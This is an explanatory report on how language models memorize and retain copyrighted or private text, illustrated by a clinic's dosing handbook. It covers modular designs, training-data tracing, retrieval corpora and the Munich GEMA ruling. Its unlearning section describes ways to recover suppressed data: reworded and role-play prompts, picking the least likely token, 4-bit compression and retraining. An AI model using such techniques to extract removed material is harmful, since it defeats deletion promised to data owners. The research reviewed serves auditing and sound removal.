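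Pouransari and colleagues suggest that data owners could own the blocks that match their data, and that deleting a block could remove that data. But the blocks are too coarse to remove a single book. In the main experiments, the researchers divided 3.2 billion documents into 4,096 groups, so the smallest blocks covered about 780,000 documents on average. Other documents on the same topic would share the book's block, and the general model would have trained on the book too. The design may also increase memorization, because fewer later texts overwrite what a block has learned, but the researchers measured recall of facts, not of wording.

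*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, introduced Engram, a large table of learned numbers inside the model. At each position in the text, a fixed formula converts the last two or three tokens, such as "Alexander the Great", into row numbers. The model fetches the numbers in those rows and adjusts how much they count according to the context. An ordinary model uses several layers of computation to work out that such words belong together, whereas Engram looks them up in one step.

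Engram improved reasoning as well as factual recall. In a comparison of two 27-billion-parameter models with the same training budget, it raised the score on a trivia test from 48.8 to 50.7 and on a set of reasoning tasks from 50.9 to 55.9. Cheng and colleagues attribute the reasoning gains to the computation that the table frees up. Engram worked best with 20–25% of the parameters that are idle at any given token. A much larger share left too little capacity for computation.

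DeepSeek's technical report *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes an open-weight model of the same name with 196 billion parameters in its Engram table and 552 billion others. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) studies a similar table for another large family of models.

Storing knowledge in a table does not legally take a book out of the weights, because anyone who downloads DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also gets the table. Different phrases can share a row, and a phrase like "starting dose" occurs in thousands of books, so no row belongs to one publisher. If a court found that the model contained a memorized chapter, the table would be part of the copy.

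### Modules that data owners train themselves

*FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) divides a model by data owner. The model is a mixture of experts, a common design in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Normally a developer trains all the experts together on all the data. With FlexOlmo, each owner receives a public model, freezes it and trains one new expert alongside it on their own machines. Because every expert has learned to work with the same public model, the developer can combine them without seeing the owners' data.

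The researchers simulated this with seven datasets, including news, creative writing and academic papers. The combined model had 37 billion parameters and averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller version with four datasets, FlexOlmo averaged 47.8, while a conventional model trained on all the data averaged 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much. When the researchers removed the news expert, the model got worse at writing news, but its performance on other tasks barely changed.

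An expert still consists of weights, so it can memorize its training data. Shi and colleagues took 10,000 documents from the mathematics dataset, prompted the model with the first 32 tokens of each and made ten attempts to recover the next 256. They succeeded for 0.7% of the documents, compared with 0.1% for a public model not trained on the dataset. Ten attempts would miss most passages that the model reproduces only rarely. The researchers consider the leakage acceptable for owners who can tolerate a small amount, and recommend differential privacy for sensitive data.

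FlexOlmo's main legal advantage is that the copyright owner can make the training copies. The handbook's publisher could train an expert on its own book and license that expert to clinics without handing over the text. This works only for owners with enough data and computing power. Each expert in the study trained on 50 billion tokens, while a handbook might have a million or two, so publishers would probably have to pool their books.

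*EMO* (2026) criticizes FlexOlmo for needing a domain label for each training text. EMO instead restricts all the tokens in a document to the same small pool of experts, so that groups of experts form without labels. This is more convenient for developers, but the groups then follow patterns in the text rather than ownership, so removing one would not remove a particular publisher's work.

| Design | What the separate part contains | Readable text? | Largest model described |
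|---|---|---|---|
| SILO | Whole documents | Yes | 1.3 billion parameters |
| Zhao and colleagues' database | Short factual entries | Yes | 382 million |
| Co-LMLM | Pieces of source text | Yes | 360 million |
| Apple's memory banks | Parameters grouped by topic | No | 1.4 billion, plus a bank of 21 billion |
| Engram | Parameters looked up by phrase | No | 748 billion, including the table |
| FlexOlmo | Parameters grouped by data owner | No | 37 billion |

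Researchers have tried the readable stores only on models that are tiny by current standards. Of the designs here, only DeepSeek's is in a large released model. It stores learned numbers, and DeepSeek adopted it for performance, not to make sources removable.

### Models trained only on open text

The other half of SILO's plan, training on licensed text alone, has made more progress. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources. Its developers used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, that performed comparably to Llama 1 and Llama 2 7B, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar computing budgets. Collections in other languages are also growing. *The German Commons* (2025) describes 154.56 billion tokens of openly licensed German text.

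Llama 1 and Llama 2 date from 2023, so Comma is far behind the models a clinic could download today. Licensing explains only part of the gap, since those newer models are also larger and had much more training. But the amount of open text sets a limit. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes of it is roughly 2 trillion tokens, while DeepSeek trained V4.1-Flash on 45 trillion tokens of text and images.

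*Open-sci-ref-0.02* (2025) compares training collections more directly by training models of the same size on the same number of tokens from each. Models trained on the Comma dataset or the English part of Common Corpus, another open collection, did worse at every size than models trained on any of the curated collections with mixed or unspecified licenses. At 1.7 billion parameters, models trained on MixtureVitae, a third permissively licensed collection, did nearly as well as those trained on FineWeb-Edu, a popular selection of educational web pages.

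MixtureVitae's result depends heavily on two of the eleven tests, both of which reward training on text that resembles instructions. On one of them it scored 0.49 and FineWeb-Edu scored 0.21. On the other nine, FineWeb-Edu scored higher, 0.64 to 0.59. The study concludes that a collection's license does not by itself predict the model's quality, because the mix and filtering of the texts also matter. Developers can narrow the gap by choosing open text more carefully, though a shortage of recent books and news is harder to fix.

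The Swiss Apertus models follow a less strict rule. Their developers used openly available web text, which is not necessarily openly licensed, and excluded sites that had opted out through robots.txt, even if they did so after the text was collected. This approach fits the European text and data mining exception better than it fits a promise to use only licensed works.

### Which abilities can leave the weights

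Facts that a model rarely needs are the easiest to move out of its weights. When Cheng and colleagues switched off the Engram table in a finished model, the model kept only 29–44% of its scores on factual tests but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the answer is in the text provided. The real split may be less clean, because removing a table that the model trained with also disrupts the model. Zhao and colleagues found that their models matched ordinary ones on five tests of language understanding, but they tested only small models.

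Expert work is harder to separate from knowledge. A doctor might ask whether a patient on a blood thinner can take a certain painkiller. To search well, the model has to link "blood thinner" to specific drug names before it reads anything. DeepSeek reports that V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, despite its 196 billion parameters of lookup memory.

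A larger datastore does not always make up for a weak model. SILO improved steadily as its datastore grew, but each datastore matched the test. When Pouransari and colleagues gave their 1.4-billion-parameter model passages from 70 terabytes of general web text, its score on specific knowledge fell slightly, from 46.9% to 46.1%. Passages from 21 gigabytes of Wikipedia raised it to 49.2%. Both kinds of retrieval slightly lowered the score on common knowledge. The models had not been trained to follow instructions, and the researchers note that a more sophisticated retrieval system could do better.

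Zhao and colleagues found that small models also struggle to use retrieved articles and get distracted by irrelevant ones. Training a model to look things up solves part of this problem. In Feldman and colleagues' analysis of one test, most errors came from retrieving the wrong fact, fewer from failing to search, and very few from misusing a fact after retrieving it. Forcing the model to search before answering raised some scores by up to 9.3 points.

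But a model that reliably uses whatever it retrieves will also use wrong results. If the search returns a child's dose for an adult patient, the model needs some knowledge of the normal range to detect the mistake, which is the kind of knowledge these designs try to remove. The clinic has no copyright reason to remove it, because a normal dose range is a fact. A model that stores the approximate dose in its weights and takes the exact figure and wording from the handbook would be safer for patients without copying any more of the publisher's text.

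## Tracing, correcting and removing a source

Suppose the clinic's agent tells a doctor that the usual starting dose of a drug is 5 mg, but the handbook's new edition has lowered it to 2.5 mg. The clinic will want to trace the old figure and correct it. If its agreement with the publisher ends, it may also have to remove the handbook. These tasks are much easier when the figure is in a corpus than when it is in a model's weights, although answers drawn from a corpus can also be wrong.

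### Matching an answer to the training data

A model's weights don't record which document each piece of knowledge came from. The nearest substitute is to search the training data for the words of the model's answer, which works only if the developer has disclosed that data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for the OLMo models. For OLMo 2 32B Instruct, it searches all 3.2 billion training documents (4.6 trillion tokens).

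The tool relies on an index that sorts every position in the training data by the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. For each answer, the software takes these steps:

1. At each position in the answer, it finds the longest run of tokens that also occurs word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the runs that are longest and contain the rarest words, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
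3. It retrieves up to ten documents that contain each run.
4. It ranks the documents by how closely they match the question and the whole answer.

The first three steps took about 4.5 seconds for answers that averaged 458 tokens.

A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model learned them from that document. Hundreds of drug leaflets may contain the phrase "the usual starting dose is". Liu and colleagues therefore warn against treating the matching documents as causes of the answer or as evidence for it. The tool also misses reworded text. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested it on code with renamed variables, and each new name broke a match. In that test, the tool ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did for snippets longer than about 15 tokens.

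### Estimating a document's influence

Training on a document pushes the weights in a particular direction. An influence estimate compares this push with the one that would make a given answer more likely:

influence = g_answer · H⁻¹ g_document

Each g is a list with one number per weight, and H⁻¹ adjusts for the model's error being more sensitive to some weights than to others. A high score predicts that a model trained without the document would be less likely to give the answer. For large models, H is too big to compute exactly, so researchers use approximations.

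In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested three approximations on small models. They trained each model with and without the sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France, to find facts that the model had learned from those sentences. They then checked whether the approximations gave those sentences high scores. At best, 35% of the ten highest-scoring sentences mentioned both parts, and for models trained on Wikipedia the best result was 26%. Most of the other high-scoring Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one part. Some fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23," also scored high.

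A sentence that mentions only Paris may have helped the model give the right answer without being the source of the fact, so these results are not simply errors. But a publisher who wants payment for a dose needs to know the source. Sindlinger and colleagues warn that influence estimates could lead to unfair payments or misplaced blame. Their models were much smaller than today's, but they cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, in which supporting documents were among the 500 highest-scoring ones in only 30–55% of cases.

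Repeated information is also hard to trace. If ten documents give the same dose, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each can get a low score even though the model learned the dose from the group. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness. It checked its estimates by training 270 small models with different groups of sentences removed, which would be far too expensive for a large model. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out that each side in a lawsuit could also choose the method that favors it.

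### Unlearning

No single weight holds the dose, so a developer cannot open the file and replace 5 with 2.5. The developer can train the model further until it gives the new answer, but the old one may return when a doctor words the question differently. Removing a text is harder. Unlearning methods change a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) distinguishes removal, which means building a model without the data, from suppression, which only makes certain outputs less likely. Most unlearning methods for language models use suppression.

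Information hidden by unlearning can often be recovered. Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, taught a model facts about invented authors, then applied four unlearning methods that did well on standard tests. A second model reworded the questions, for example as role-play, and tried again when an attempt failed. It recovered the facts in 72.8–84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% before unlearning. The test covered only two invented authors, and an AI judge scored the answers.

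Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, found a simpler way to recover invented postcodes. One unlearning method makes each correct character less and less probable, until the model produces nonsense when asked for the code. The correct character then tends to be the least likely one, so the researchers recovered up to 97% of the postcodes by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each position.

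Compressing a model can also undo unlearning. Users often store each weight with 4 bits instead of 16 so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Four bits allow only 16 values, and rounding to the nearest one can erase the small changes that unlearning made. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), models kept an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge after unlearning, but 83% after 4-bit compression. A clinic that compresses a downloaded model to run it on a workstation could unintentionally restore text that unlearning had removed.

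Further training can also restore suppressed material. In Liu and Mireshghallah's *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, fine-tuning on one novelist's books brought back passages by other authors. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), retraining recovered at least 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

The largest recent comparison of unlearning methods, *Measure, Don't Optimize* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the outcome depends heavily on how a developer applies a method. It covers 398 models, each put through one of eight methods. In 85% of them, the forgotten information was more accessible in the model's internal computations than in a model that had never seen it. The researchers then retrained some of the models on facts about a few forgotten authors and tested them on the others. With two of the methods, 70–80% of the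 remaining facts came back when the deletion was shallow, but only 0–2.5% when it was deep. Tests of the models' answers did not reliably show how much information was left inside. When the researchers trained a model to score better on their internal measure, more of the facts came back.

Some newer unlearning methods are harder to undo. With the method in *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025), none of the forgotten material returned after compression, and retraining on some of the forgotten topics brought back only 9 of 60 answers on the other topics. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) is more relevant to copyright because it measured word-for-word recall. After 4-bit compression, recall was below 6 on a 100-point scale for news articles and below 1 for books.

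Most of these experiments tested facts, usually ones the researchers had recently taught the model, rather than the wording of books from its original training. A high recovery rate for facts overstates the copyright problem, because a handbook's publisher has no copyright claim if the model can still state the dose. But a low recovery rate for exact wording can understate the problem. *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can pass a word-for-word test and still produce text derived from the work. Unlearning may therefore reduce a developer's exposure, but it does not prove that the model retains nothing of the book.

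### Retraining and the Munich judgment

A developer can be sure that a file did not affect a model only by training without it. That is expensive. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token. For a model with 8 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, this gives

6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10²³ operations

A processor that completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second would need about 500,000 hours. At $2 an hour, that is $1 million, excluding staff, failed runs and later stages of training. The largest models cost far more. A developer would therefore want to collect removal requests and handle them together when it trains its next model. Designs such as FlexOlmo, which gives each data owner a separate part of the model, are meant to avoid full retraining.

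Even retraining may not remove everything. If a hospital's website carries the handbook's dosing chapter, deleting the publisher's own file leaves that copy in the training data. Facts are even harder to remove. Sindlinger and colleagues trained a model on Wikipedia that answered correctly on about 660 of the 3,221 facts they tested. They then removed the sentences they could find that mentioned both parts of those facts, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. The new model got only 261 of those facts wrong. Some of its correct answers may be good guesses, since the test was multiple choice.

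The Munich court in the case over song lyrics rejected OpenAI's request for six months to comply. OpenAI had said that training a new model takes that long, according to the judgment published in Gesetze Bayern (2025), the Bavarian state's legal database. The court replied that OpenAI had known about the infringements since GEMA's warning letter of November 6, 2024, more than a year earlier, and could have trained a new model in that time. It added that an injunction always causes hardship and that OpenAI could take a license. The court also said that if current technology cannot prevent memorization, the mining exception does not cover training on protected works.

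Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* says the court acknowledged that training data is hard to remove from a model, but still held the provider responsible for preventing further infringement. The law firm suggests filters, licensing and retraining. If the court's order survives the appeal, a filter alone would not satisfy it, because it also bans storing the lyrics at issue in Germany.

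The court's timetable is reasonable for nine songs and a company that trains new models regularly. It would be much harder to meet if thousands of owners made separate demands, each with its own deadline. Licensing might then be the only practical way to comply, which would favor the companies that can afford it.

### Logs, editions and deletion in a corpus

The clinic can give every passage in its corpus an identifier linked to the document, edition and page it came from. For each question a doctor asks, the system can log the time, the model version, the answer and the identifiers of the passages it placed in the model's input. If the agent states a dose of 5 mg, the clinic can check the log to see whether a passage from the old edition was in the input. If not, the figure probably came from the weights.

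To correct the dose, the clinic replaces the passage and computes a new vector for it. The agent can then use the new text to answer the next question. The clinic should also record when each edition of the handbook was in use, because if a patient is harmed, someone may need to know which text the agent had access to at the time.

Deletion takes longer because there are more copies than the clinic might expect. The clinic has to delete the original file, everything the retrieval system made from it, saved answers and backups. The logs may also contain the handbook if they store whole passages. A safer log stores only the identifier and a hash, which is a short code computed from the text. The same text always gives the same code, but nobody can realistically turn the code back into the text. After deletion, anyone with a lawful copy of the handbook could still use the hash to check which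 passage the agent had read.

A log proves what was in the model's input. It does not prove that the model used it, or used it correctly.

### Citations that do not support the answer

A model can cite a real, relevant page for a claim that the page does not make. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports from web searches, then used an AI judge to check whether each cited page supported the sentence that cited it. For the 11 leading hosted models, at least 94% of the links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but only 39–77% of the citations supported the claim.

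More searching made the citations worse. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls, such as searches, from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They think the models lose track of which information came from which source when they have to combine so many sources.

Other tests give very different figures. *DeepTRACE* (2025) found citation accuracy of 40–68% for three AI search engines, while *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) mentions a test that found 78–94%. The tests used different questions and standards of support, and the models are older than current ones. None of the figures is a reliable estimate for a clinic whose agent reads a few passages from one book. Its task is closer to the short searches, where both models did best,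 but about a fifth of the citations failed even there.

The clinic has the source, which gives it an advantage over someone checking web citations. If an answer puts the dose in quotation marks and names a passage, ordinary software can check that the passage contains those exact words. A doctor or another model still has to compare a paraphrase with the passage.

### When the weights disagree with the text

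If the weights contain the old dose and the retrieved passage gives the new one, the model may answer with either. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) tested this kind of conflict with 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each came with a one-sentence document that gave a wrong answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash received the document together with the question, they followed it 98–99% of the time. When the models answered from their weights before seeing the document, the rate fell to 85% for Claude and 84% for GPT-5.5. All five models in the study followed the document less often when the fact was well known. For Llama 4 Maverick, the rate was 85% for obscure facts and 54% for popular ones.

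Suppose 200 of the clinic's questions in a year concern a dose that has changed. At GPT-5.5's rates, the model would fail to follow the new text about 3 times if it saw that text with the question, and about 32 times if it answered before seeing it. The agent should therefore search before it answers.

Doses may be harder to correct than this test suggests. The keynote paper *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models are less likely to follow a text about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Jeripity Venkata used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film. However, the documents that models followed in that test were false, so a model could also repeat a typing mistake in the clinic's corpus that turns 2.5 mg into 25 mg.

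### What an outside auditor can check

An auditor who wants to know whether a model still contains a handbook chapter can learn much more if the weights are published. With the weights, the auditor can calculate the probability of any passage, whereas someone testing a hosted model might need thousands of tries to get the model to produce it, and a filter might block it every time. The auditor can also look for correct answers among the model's lowest-ranked candidates, or retrain the model to see whether removed text returns. Hu and colleagues argue that examining outputs alone is far from adequate for confirming that information is gone.

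Published weights do not reveal the training data. If a model assigns a very high probability to a distinctive passage, that is good evidence that the passage was in its training data. A low probability is little evidence that it wasn't, since models memorize almost nothing from most of the books they train on. The publisher would need Moonshot's records to find out whether the company used the handbook.

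When an auditor cannot measure something in a hosted model, a court can sometimes help by ordering the provider to disclose training records or stored conversations, such as those OpenAI had to keep for the publishers' lawsuit. Conversations show what real users received, which no test of the weights can show. But they exist only if the provider kept them, and getting them may take years of litigation.

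When a hosted provider fixes a model, outsiders may be unable to tell whether it removed a source's text from the model or only filtered it from the output. If a developer publishes repaired weights, anyone can test them, but copies already downloaded remain unchanged.

### When the publisher withdraws the license

Suppose the publisher ends the clinic's license to use the handbook with its agent. The contract decides how long the clinic has to stop using the handbook and whether it may keep any answers. Without special terms, the clinic's position would be roughly as follows.

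| Arrangement | What the clinic must do | What it cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model, no handbook supplied | Nothing, because it made no copies | Any handbook text in the developer's weights |
| Downloaded model, answering from its weights | Delete any version it fine-tuned on the handbook, with the training files and backups | Handbook text that was already in the original weights, and fine-tuned copies it gave to others |
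| Hosted model with retrieval | Delete its own corpus and index, and have the provider delete uploads, indexes and stored passages | Copies the provider must keep for legal reasons, and quotations in patients' records |
| Downloaded model with a local corpus | Delete the corpus, index, saved answers and backups | Quotations in patients' records, and files that staff have sent elsewhere |

A clinic that fine-tuned a model can remove the handbook by going back to the weights it originally downloaded, so it does not need unlearning. If it also trained on other texts, it can repeat the fine-tuning without the handbook, which takes hours or days for a small collection.

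If the handbook was in the developer's own training data, the clinic's license makes no difference. The publisher would have to ask the developer to filter the text now and leave it out of the next model.

With retrieval through a hosted model, the clinic depends on the provider to confirm the deletion. It should ask in advance how long the provider keeps backups and logs, and whether a court order in another case could force the provider to retain them. If the clinic sent only selected passages, there is less to delete, but over months of questions those passages could add up to a large part of the book.

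Quotations in patients' records are harder to remove, because clinics generally have to keep those records for years and should not alter them. The license should therefore let the clinic keep existing quotations. The clinic can avoid much of the problem by having the agent record a dose and a page number instead of quoting a paragraph.

After the deletion, the agent will still answer questions about doses, but from its weights, possibly with the old figure. The clinic should set the agent to decline when it finds no passage, or give it another source. The clinic's doctors could also write their own table of doses, unless the license or, in the European Union, the publisher's database right prevents it.

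## Local reference corpora for agents

A clinic that already indexes its handbook can add treatment guidelines, drug safety notices or an encyclopedia. Its agent could then search this library before the web, or instead of it. In the tests so far, agents have done about as well with a stored library as with live web search, but mostly on questions whose answers the researchers knew to be in the library.

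### Why keep a library

Local reference corpora often start from frustration with web search. In *Giving Your AI Agent a Library Card*, an account of working with agents, the software developer Shumate writes that "Web search is a slot machine." Different sessions produced different research, repeated the same lookups and filled the model's input with large blocks of text.

Search results do change a lot. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) ran the same web searches twice, about three months apart, for 2,000 questions from each of two quiz collections. It measured the overlap between the two sets of top three pages by dividing the number of pages on both lists by the number of different pages across the two lists. The overlap averaged 0.47 for one collection and 0.40 for the other. Two shared pages would give 0.5 and one would give 0.2, so a typical question kept one or two of its pages.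 An AI judge that used the pages to check answers was about as reliable with the new ones, so different pages are not necessarily worse evidence. But the clinic could not expect a repeat of last spring's search to show what the agent saw.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) adds that a search company can change its ranking without notice, and recommends saving the raw results. If the clinic only wants a record, saving them is cheaper than building a library.

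Privacy is another reason. A live search sends the agent's query to a search company, and opening a page lets the site's owner see that somebody requested it. With a local corpus, these requests stay inside the clinic, but the doctors' questions stay there only if the clinic also runs the model in-house.

A local reference corpus also keeps working when the internet connection fails or an online service refuses further requests. Without one, a coding agent that reaches the request limit of an online documentation service may rely on its weights and confidently suggest functions that a later version of the software removed, and a clinical agent could just as confidently give an outdated dose.

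Finally, the clinic can inspect every source before the agent uses it. Sharifymoghaddam, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *CMASS*, point out that commercial search services hide how they retrieve evidence, so an agent's score can change even if the agent has not.

### Sites that block or charge bots

Website owners increasingly block AI bots or ask their operators to pay. Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, began blocking AI crawlers by default on new customers' sites in July 2025. It also started testing a payment system in which the server answers a bot's request with a price and sends the page only if the bot repeats the request with an agreement to pay.

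An agent searching the live web runs into these refusals mid-task and may end up answering from whichever sites it can access. Someone building a library can deal with each refusal once, by asking for permission, buying a license or choosing another source. But building a library gives them no right to bypass a block, and a site that blocks the agent will usually also block the crawler that fills the library.

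Suppose each page visit costs 1 cent, and the clinic's agent opens ten pages for each of 5,700 questions a year. That is 57,000 visits, or $570. If those visits cover only 2,000 different pages, and the clinic stores copies and fetches each page four times a year, it pays for 8,000 visits, or $80. A publisher that charges by the visit therefore has a reason to forbid stored copies, so the clinic would have to check whether the fee allows them.

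### Building one from Wikipedia

English Wikipedia is a good first source because it is large and free, and its license allows copying. It has more than 7 million articles, totaling about 5 billion words. Kiwix, a nonprofit that packages websites for offline reading, offers the whole encyclopedia as a single file. In 2025 this file was a little over 110 GB with pictures and about half that without. An agent needs only the text, which the Wikimedia Foundation publishes as a compressed database file of about 25 GB.

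*HybridResearcher* (2026) describes a local corpus of 21 million documents, which started from the June 2026 version of this file and added selected web pages from FineWeb, a large public collection. Training the agent required many searches, and the researchers said they used a local corpus because of the cost of commercial search and changes to the web over time.

A clinic could build its own library in five steps:

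1. Choose sources by looking at what the doctors ask. A log of past questions is a better guide than a list of respected titles.
2. Record the rights for each document: the owner, the license and its version, any limits on AI use, and the date on which permission ends.
3. Save a dated snapshot, with the original address and a hash of the text, and never overwrite it. A later edition goes in as a new document.
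4. Extract the text, split it into passages and build two indexes, one of words and one of vectors.
5. Repeat the download on a schedule. By comparing hashes, the software can find the passages that changed and compute new vectors only for those.

The keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, and the usual scoring formula, BM25, gives rare words more weight. In simplified form, a word's weight is ln(N/n), where N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word. With 30 million passages, a drug name found in 300 of them has a weight of ln(100,000), or about 11.5, while "dose", found in 300,000, has a weight of ln(100), or about 4.6. This works well for drug names and codes, but vectors are better when the doctor and the book use different words.

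Software can merge the two lists by rank. In one common method, a passage gets 1/(60 + rank) points from each list it appears on. Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues use this method to combine several keyword searches. A passage that is third on one list and tenth on the other scores 1/63 + 1/70, or about 0.030, so it ranks above a passage that is first on one list and missing from the other, which scores 1/61, or about 0.016.

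The embedding model that computes the vectors also has a license. *The Commercial Tax* (2026) traces a non-commercial restriction in a widely used retrieval model to one of its training datasets, and notes that none of the three systems built on it disclosed this. It also found a commercially licensed model that retrieved about as well. The paper warns that suppliers can change a hosted embedding model without changing its name. New question vectors might then not match the stored passage vectors, and the clinic would have to recompute the whole index. The clinic can avoid this by running its own copy of the embedding model.

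United Nations University's *do we need premium ai for every question* describes a document assistant that limits which documents staff can see by tagging each one as organization-wide or specific to one office. Staff in Nairobi see the global policies and their own office's guidance, but not Geneva's internal procedures. A clinic could separate its general references from personnel files in the same way.

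### How much space it needs

Five billion words are about 6.8 billion tokens at the ratio used earlier for the handbook page. Splitting them into 30 million passages gives roughly 230 tokens per passage, ignoring overlaps. The table's figure for the keyword index is based on about 1.4 bytes per token, the ratio in Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues' index, which takes up 559 GB for 400 billion tokens.

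| Part of the library | Calculation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 5 billion words × 6 bytes | 30 GB |
| Keyword index | 6.8 billion tokens × 1.4 bytes | 9.5 GB |
| Vectors at two bytes per number | 30 million × 1,024 × 2 bytes | 61 GB |
| Vectors at one bit per number | 30 million × 1,024 ÷ 8 bytes | 3.8 GB |

The whole library fits on a laptop in either form, so the difference in size matters more for memory and speed than for storage. To compare a question with every passage, the software has to read every vector. If the computer's memory delivers 50 GB per second, reading 61 GB takes 1.2 seconds and reading 3.8 GB takes 0.08 seconds. Many laptops also have less than 61 GB of memory.

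The one-bit version keeps only the sign of each number, and the software compares two vectors by counting their matching signs. This loses detail, so a sensible design uses the one-bit vectors to pick the best 1,000 passages, then compares those again using the two-byte vectors on disk. The second step reads only about 2 MB.

Computing the vectors is the slow part. If a graphics processor handles 50,000 tokens per second, computing them for Wikipedia takes about 38 hours. The handbook is much smaller. It has 2 million tokens, and starting a new passage every 160 tokens gives 12,500 passages. At two bytes per number, their vectors take up about 26 MB.

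### Stored corpora and live search compared

The most thorough tests of stored corpora were designed for fair experiments, not as clinical tools. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs BrowseComp, a set of deliberately obscure questions for web agents, with a fixed corpus of 100,195 web pages. People checked that the corpus contained the evidence for 830 questions, and most of the other pages look relevant but do not help. *DeepResearchGym* (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to replacing web search. It indexes about 87 million popular English pages from ClueWeb22, a 2022 web collection, and separately more than 180 million from FineWeb.

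Ning and colleagues then ran existing agents on 1,000 questions, once with each agent's usual commercial search service and once with the stored pages from 2022. *Benchmarking Hybrid Deep Research Across Database Querying and Web Search* (2026) made a similar comparison on 380 tasks that need both a web search and a database query. It used one open-weight model, Qwen3.5, in two agent frameworks, smolagents and MiroFlow.

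| Agent | Measure | Live or commercial search | Stored corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher | Key points covered | 60.6% | 64.7% |
| GPT-Researcher | Support for cited claims | 89.1% | 85.4% |
| OpenDeepSearch | Key points covered | 32.9% | 42.8% |
| smolagents | Average success over eight tries | 32.8% | 32.4% |
| smolagents | Solved at least once in eight tries | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| MiroFlow | Average success over eight tries | 32.4% | 32.8% |
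| MiroFlow | Solved at least once in eight tries | 66.3% | 63.4% |

The differences are mostly small, and neither the stored corpus nor live search is consistently better. But the design of both tests favors the stored corpus. Ning and colleagues' key points came from pages that people had clicked on in ClueWeb22, the collection their agents searched. The 2026 tasks drew their public evidence mainly from Wikipedia and FineWeb, which also made up the fixed corpus. The results therefore show that a stored corpus can replace live search when it contains the answer, but they provide little evidence of how often a given library will contain it.

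How much a local index saves depends on the number of searches. In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran 5.76 million searches on their own index to produce training examples for an agent. Commercial services would have charged between $5,760 and $28,800. The local index had no search fees or rate limits, although they did not count the cost of the hardware. At the same commercial prices, ten searches for each of the clinic's 5,700 questions would cost $57 to $285 a year. Saving that amount would hardly cover the time it takes to set up a library.

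The speed advantage of a local index is also modest. Ning and colleagues' system usually answered a search in under half a second, faster than the commercial services they tested. But in *MedProbeBench* (2026), a test on clinical guidelines, models with ordinary web search took 35 to 114 seconds per task, while one commercial research agent took over three minutes and another took over six. The model probably spends most of that time reading and writing, which a local index does not speed up much.

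### Finding the passage in a larger library

Scores on BrowseComp-Plus have risen quickly. In August 2025, Chen and colleagues reported 55.9% for GPT-5 with keyword search and 70.1% with vector search. In November 2026, *CORE* (Vuong, Pham and colleagues) reported 94.9% with GPT-5.4.

The same system did much worse on larger corpora. It answered 51.3% of the questions in a test on 6 million Wikipedia articles and 68.4% in a test on 553 million web documents. Size alone can't explain this, since the largest corpus gave the middle score and each test had its own questions. But a corpus assembled around the test questions is easier to search than one collected for other reasons.

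The way an agent searches greatly affects its accuracy, even with the same library. Vuong and colleagues match questions against long passages, which give enough context for a good match, but show the agent only the most relevant snippet of each. The agent can then ask for more of the surrounding text. On BrowseComp-Plus, one open-weight model scored 62.6% with plain vector search, 70.8% with snippets, and 80.1% when it could also expand the snippets and repeats were left out. Without any library, it scored 4.6%.

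A small reference corpus, such as a handbook, may not need an index. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let an agent search the raw files with ordinary commands, such as one that prints every line containing a given word. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 80.0% on BrowseComp-Plus this way, compared with 69.0% using vector search, and the test cost $1,016 instead of $1,440. New files are searchable as soon as someone saves them. The method gets less accurate and more expensive as the corpus grows, so it is less suitable for an encyclopedia.

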